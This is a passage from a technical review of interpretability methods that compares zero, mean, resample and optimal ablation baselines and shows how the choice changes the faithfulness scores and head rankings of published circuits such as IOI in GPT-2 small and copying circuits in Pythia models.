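*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings identify those backup heads on IOI, using a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Rankings based on ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation. The paper's own method, which tests heads in combination, scored at least 0.94 with every replacement it tried. Ablating components together evidently matters more for finding backups than choosing the right replacement value. Optimal ablation wasn't tested, but a better constant for one head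 wouldn't show what that head does when others fail.

Resampling has a stricter condition for a score of 0 than optimal ablation does. If the loss is 0 only when two outputs are identical, a resample gap of 0 means that no permitted swap changes the output. By the proof, the optimal gap must then also be 0. But the optimal gap can be 0 when the resample gap isn't, as the example with the sign of $A + B$ shows. A resample gap of 0 is therefore strong evidence that the network doesn't use the component's information on that distribution.

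A large resample gap is harder to interpret. In the two-input classifier, most of the 2.25 measures how confidently the network follows a false signal. Researchers can use this result to tell whether the network responds to the component, but not how much performance depends on having the component's information. Li and Janson's objection is convincing on the second question.

Optimal ablation can also test whether a component sorts inputs into a few classes. Li and Janson suggest training several constants and using the best one for each input. If three constants are enough to preserve performance, for example, the component may only need to distinguish three classes. The replacement then depends on the base input, as in causal scrubbing, so this version is not a total ablation.

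### What the best constant depends on

The best constant may be a value the component never produces. In the example with the sign of $A + B$, 0 works but neither of $A$'s ordinary values does. If $A$ is fixed at +1, for example, the sum is 0 whenever $B$ is −1. Optimal ablation gets its low score here by putting the network in an unfamiliar state, which is what resampling was supposed to avoid. Li and Janson would answer that a constant adds no information about the input and no new computation. That is true, but the later layers may still be working in a way they normally don't.

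The constant also depends on the loss function. Suppose a component outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, and the network outputs this number unchanged. The best constant is the mean, 1, under squared error and the median, 0, under absolute error. On another task, where the component outputs 10 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, the best constant under squared error is 5. Resampling also depends on the task through its source distribution, but its choice of replacements doesn't depend on the loss.

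Li and Janson normally train the constants to match the original model's predictions, while *MIB* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for locating circuits, trains them to predict the right answers in the task's dataset. If the original model makes mistakes, a constant trained on right answers may correct them. The ablated network could then outperform the original, which would make its gap negative. Li and Janson prefer the original predictions partly to prevent this, since no ablated network can match those predictions better than the original model does.

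The best constant for a component also depends on which other components are ablated, so Li and Janson train new constants for each circuit they evaluate. *MIB* computes each component's constant once, in advance, and uses it throughout the search. This takes much less compute, but constants that are each optimal alone may not be optimal together.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

Training the constants to match the original predictions doesn't guarantee that a circuit explains them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) tested whether circuits give the same answers as the full model, separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On IOI, GPT-2 small chose the wrong one of the two names in only 884 of 100,000 prompts. When optimal constants replaced the components outside the manual circuit, the circuit matched nearly all of the model's right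 answers but only 10% of its wrong ones, and chose the right name on the other 90%.

Resampling matched more of the model's mistakes than optimal constants did (40.6%) but fewer of its right answers (91.2%). It reproduced more of the mistakes in seven of eight circuits for IOI and a task about Python docstrings. The constants are trained to minimize average loss, and the model gets about 99% of the IOI prompts used to train them right, so there's little pressure to preserve whatever causes the mistakes.

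This result doesn't clearly favor resampling. Zhang and colleagues took the replacements from three-name prompts with the same template, which makes the ablation partial. A replacement that disturbs the circuit may also make it choose the wrong name more often, and with only two names, some of those wrong answers will match the model's mistakes by chance. The lower score on right answers fits this explanation.

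Another experiment avoids that problem by restoring parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues added the outputs of selected heads at selected positions to the manual circuit. Under mean ablation on new prompts, the share of reproduced mistakes rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced only 20% of the mistakes with the same loss of right answers. Under resampling, the additions raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 41% to 61% and agreement on right answers from 91% to 98%.

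Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. Replacing their activations for the original object, such as "bone", with activations for "snack" made the extended circuit switch to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where it had newly reproduced the model's mistake. The circuit could do the task without the object information, and did better without it on these prompts, but that information helped determine the model's actual answer.

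## How much do findings change when another baseline is used?

Changing the baseline can make the same published circuit look like a good account of a model or a useless one. Miller and colleagues showed this in 2024 by retesting three circuits that other researchers had found. In each test, they left the circuit intact, ablated everything outside it, and measured how much of the full model's performance remained, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

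### Three published circuits

Researchers score the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablation. Wang and colleagues reported 87%, using average activations over three-name prompts. Miller and colleagues instead used activations from individual three-name prompts and got consistently lower scores. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated components, but not when they ablated connections.

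The baseline accounts for only part of the range in scores, because other choices also affected them. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score, to a median well over 100% when the test also distinguished token positions. Ablating at every position lowered it. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the ablated model preferred the wrong name. Miller and colleagues think such scores would have given the original researchers much less confidence in their circuit and might have led them to a different one.

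Findings also depend on how mean ablation is done, because the score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. This makes sense, since an average over one prompt is a resampled activation. If a component's activations have covariance $\Sigma$, an average over $n$ independent prompts differs from the true mean by a random error with covariance $\Sigma/n$. Adding prompts therefore moves the experiment gradually from resampling to mean ablation.

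The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89%, but averaging each prompt's percentage gives 138%. Averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores on the real prompts. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

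The second circuit completes Python docstrings by predicting the function's next parameter name in a small, four-layer attention-only model. Heimersheim and Janiak, who found the circuit in 2023, tested it by resampling components and counting how often the model ranked the right name first. Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, and the circuit did much better with average activations than with resampled ones. They conclude that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted the circuit less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had replaced connections with their averages.

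The baseline made the largest difference for the third circuit, which Nanda and colleagues had found in the language model Pythia-2.8B. The model must complete prompts such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of" with football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the connections outside the circuit with resampled activations instead of averages, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%.

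The 0% partly reflects how Miller and colleagues chose the source prompts. Ablating the whole model with averages reduces its accuracy to chance, about a third. Ablating the whole model with activations from another prompt makes it output the answer to that prompt. Miller and colleagues always chose a prompt about a player of a different sport, so the fully ablated model also scored 0%. If they had drawn players at random from three equally common sports, it would have scored about 33%, because a third of the draws would have had the right sport.

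The result still shows that the circuit couldn't outweigh a signal for the wrong sport from the rest of the model. With averages outside the circuit, there was no such signal. The result would refute a claim that the circuit was complete, but it doesn't refute the claim of Nanda and colleagues, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport.

### A small advantage under resampling

Makou and colleagues used several baselines to test whether their copying circuits in five Pythia models specialize in common or rare tokens. They started with the connections found in all five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control). They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others. If the added connections are specialized, they should help mainly on their own condition.

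The table gives the change in accuracy on the connections' own condition, followed by the average change on the others, in percentage points.

| Model | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
| 160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| 410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| 1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| 1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

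Under resampling, the connections helped slightly more on their own condition in every model, with p-values of at most 0.028. A p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if there were no real one. Under mean ablation, every model's p-value was at least 0.093. Under zero ablation, the advantage was at most 1.2 points.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the resampled activations and not from specialized circuits. If the circuits really processed rare tokens differently, the difference should also appear under other baselines. They also doubted that the extra connections were specialized because only 1% to 2% of them turned up in all three repetitions of the search, and they couldn't do the task by themselves. The corrupted prompts used random tokens from the same band as the original prompts, so the search may have produced the advantage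 by favouring connections that happened to work well with the resampled activations.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears from the p-values. In the three largest models, the advantage was bigger under mean ablation than under resampling: 6.8 points versus 1.6 in the 410M model, 6.9 versus 2.8 in the 1B model, and 4.8 versus 2.3 in the 1.4B model. A large average advantage can miss statistical significance if it varies a lot or comes from few measurements. When Makou and colleagues added a band of very rare tokens, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three repetitions for every model, and the p-value was 0.041 in two of them. They call these p-values exploratory because the measurements aren't independent.

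Zero ablation isn't a fair test in most of the models. It reduced the accuracy of the three largest models' circuits to less than 0.4%, which left almost nothing to compare. In the smallest model, adding the connections lowered accuracy. Accuracy clearly improved only in the 160M model, where the connections helped as much on the other conditions as on their own.

The researchers are more careful about their second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. Under resampling, only the 410M model's circuits had a significant advantage on their own frequency band, 1.9 points. This fell to 0.2 points under zero ablation and to about zero under mean ablation. But in a direct comparison of the baselines, neither drop was significant after correcting for testing five models. The researchers point out that a result can be significant under one baseline and not under another without a real difference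 between the two, and this caution also applies to the copying task.

Their main finding depends less on the choice of baseline. The supposedly specialized connections helped other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own under resampling, and 66% to 96% as much under mean ablation. Both baselines therefore suggest that most of the benefit is general, although the 66%, which came from the largest model, is consistent with more specialization.

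### Circuits found with one baseline and tested with another

The accuracy of whole circuits changed much more than the advantage did. Makou and colleagues used resampling to find their circuits. When they also tested the circuits with resampling, average accuracy on the circuits' own conditions ranged from 42% to 96% across models. With mean ablation, it ranged from 14% to 68%, and the accuracy of the largest model's circuits fell from 88% to roughly 15%.

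This reverses the pattern in Miller and colleagues' experiments, where averages gave higher scores. The difference probably has to do with how the corrupted prompts were built. Each prompt in the copying task has 21 tokens, and the corrupted version changes only the last five. A Pythia model's activation at one position can't depend on later tokens, so the first 16 positions have the same activations in both versions. Swapping one version's activations for the other's at these positions changes nothing, so the search can drop connections that matter only there. Mean ablation replaces the activations at all 21 positions, so it disrupts dropped connections that resample ablation had left intact.

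*Circuit Condensation* also selected its circuits with activations from corrupted prompts, and its docstring circuits scored 0.00 under mean ablation in two models. A search can only identify which connections matter under the baseline it uses, so its circuits often do badly under another. The docstring circuit that Miller and colleagues tested is an exception, since its discoverers used resampled activations but it did better with averages. However, they found it by hand, so no automatic search had fitted it to one baseline.

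Drori's circuit for a nonsense rule shows the opposite risk, that a circuit can pass the test it was selected for without being faithful. Drori used zero ablation both to find circuits and to score them, and didn't test them with resampled activations, so the experiments can't show how much of the problem is specific to zeros. Retesting the nonsense circuit with resampled activations would be worthwhile, because a search that relied on exact zeros outside the circuit didn't select for circuits that work when those activations vary. But failure alone wouldn't prove that the circuit is unfaithful, because the copying circuits also fail when the baseline changes.

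The choice of baseline can also affect how many of the model's mistakes a circuit appears to reproduce. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the IOI circuit, restoring the selected heads raised the share of reproduced mistakes by 61 percentage points under mean ablation but by only 20 under resampling. A researcher using either baseline would conclude that the original circuit had left out something that contributes to the mistakes, but would estimate the omission to be about three times as large under mean ablation.

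It is harder to establish whether a different baseline leads to a different circuit. It clearly does in Miller and colleagues' compiled network, but circuits in trained models also change for other reasons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared two ways of estimating which components matter, using the same pairs of normal and corrupted prompts for both. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while one of the methods gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Méloux and colleagues also found that repeating a search on resampled data could change a circuit more than changing the baseline did. A difference between two single circuits is therefore poor evidence that the baseline caused it.

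### Comparisons within one baseline

Some findings hardly change, especially those that compare two ablations with the same kind of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a good example. The method looks for the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as backups for the Name Mover Heads. It measures how much the output changes when a researcher ablates head $u$ in the intact model, then repeats the measurement after removing the three Name Mover Heads. If $E(u)$ is the size of the first effect and $E(u \mid S)$ the size of the second, the head's score is

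$$E(u \mid S) - E(u).$$

A backup head should have a high score, because it matters much more once the heads it backs up are ablated. The simpler alternative ranks heads by $E(u)$ alone. The table shows how well each ranking separates the eight backups from the other 133 candidates, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Gaussian replacement is random noise with the same mean and spread as the head's usual activations.

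| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth after removing the Name Mover Heads | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The second ranking probably varies so much less partly because of the subtraction. If a replacement disturbs the network in a way unrelated to backups, it will often do so both before and after the researcher removes the Name Mover Heads, so the subtraction cancels part of the disturbance. The choice of replacement still has some effect, since zero gives the lowest result for both rankings and the mean gives the highest.

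This is a limited test of resampling, however. The researchers drew one activation for each head from all prompts and positions, then used it throughout a set of measurements so that differences between draws wouldn't affect the subtraction. This makes the replacement a constant taken from a real input rather than a new draw for each prompt. The four versions may also rank some heads differently despite their similar scores.

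Li and Janson's rankings on the same task give some independent support. Their rankings from mean and resample ablation agreed about equally well with the counterfactual ranking, while the ranking from zero ablation agreed much less. Rankings may therefore change less between mean and resample ablation than when either is replaced with zero ablation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also relies on comparisons within one baseline. It studies six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and IOI, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers found a circuit for each task, set its components to zero, and measured the drop in accuracy. They compared this with the drops from zeroing other tasks' circuits and from zeroing a random set of components of the same size and type.

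When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit did little more damage than removing another task's. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with the other. Removing a task's own circuit did far more damage when the circuits were made of individual neurons. The researchers repeated the experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation and report that their conclusions still hold, which makes it less likely that the results depend on using zeros. But the mean is also a fixed value, and both sets of tests used circuits found with paired prompts, so they don't show what would happen if the removed components were given resampled activations.

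Large differences can also persist when both the baseline and the kind of experiment change. Makou and colleagues used mean ablation to check that their small two-rule transformers relied on different components for copying from the prompt and for recalling a memorized answer. In one model, ablating attention heads reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 0% and left recall at 100%. Ablating MLPs reduced recall to 20% and left copying at 99%. They then used resampling to search for circuits in the six models that passed this check. In all six, the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. Both baselines could detect this contrast partly because it was far larger than the advantage of one to three points in the copying experiment.

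### What "resampling" meant in these experiments

The evidence so far supports trusting large contrasts and well-separated rankings more than exact faithfulness scores. There is less evidence on whether independent resampling changes a researcher's conclusions, because few of these experiments used it.

For IOI, Miller and colleagues took replacements from a prompt with the same template, place and object as the original but different names. For the sports task, they used a prompt about a player of a different sport. Makou and colleagues kept the first 16 tokens of each copying prompt. These ablations are all partial because the replacement input shares something with the original. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used an activation that was independent of the base input, but only one for each head in each set of measurements.

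The experiments often changed two things at once. Switching from a paired prompt to an average changes the replacement from a real activation to an artificial one and removes information that the two prompts share. Losing that shared information could account for much of the drop in accuracy on the copying task. Separating the two effects would require a third condition that takes activations from independently drawn inputs and averages the results over many draws. If the circuits did well with paired prompts but badly with both averages and independent draws, the lost information would be the more likely cause. If they did badly only with averages, the more likely cause would be the artificial activations.

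The largest model in any of these comparisons has about 4 billion parameters, and the study that used it compared only zero and mean ablation. The comparisons that included resampling used GPT-2 small, the four-layer docstring model and Pythia models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, mostly on tasks with short, artificial prompts. These results don't show whether rankings would be as stable in much larger models or on ordinary text.
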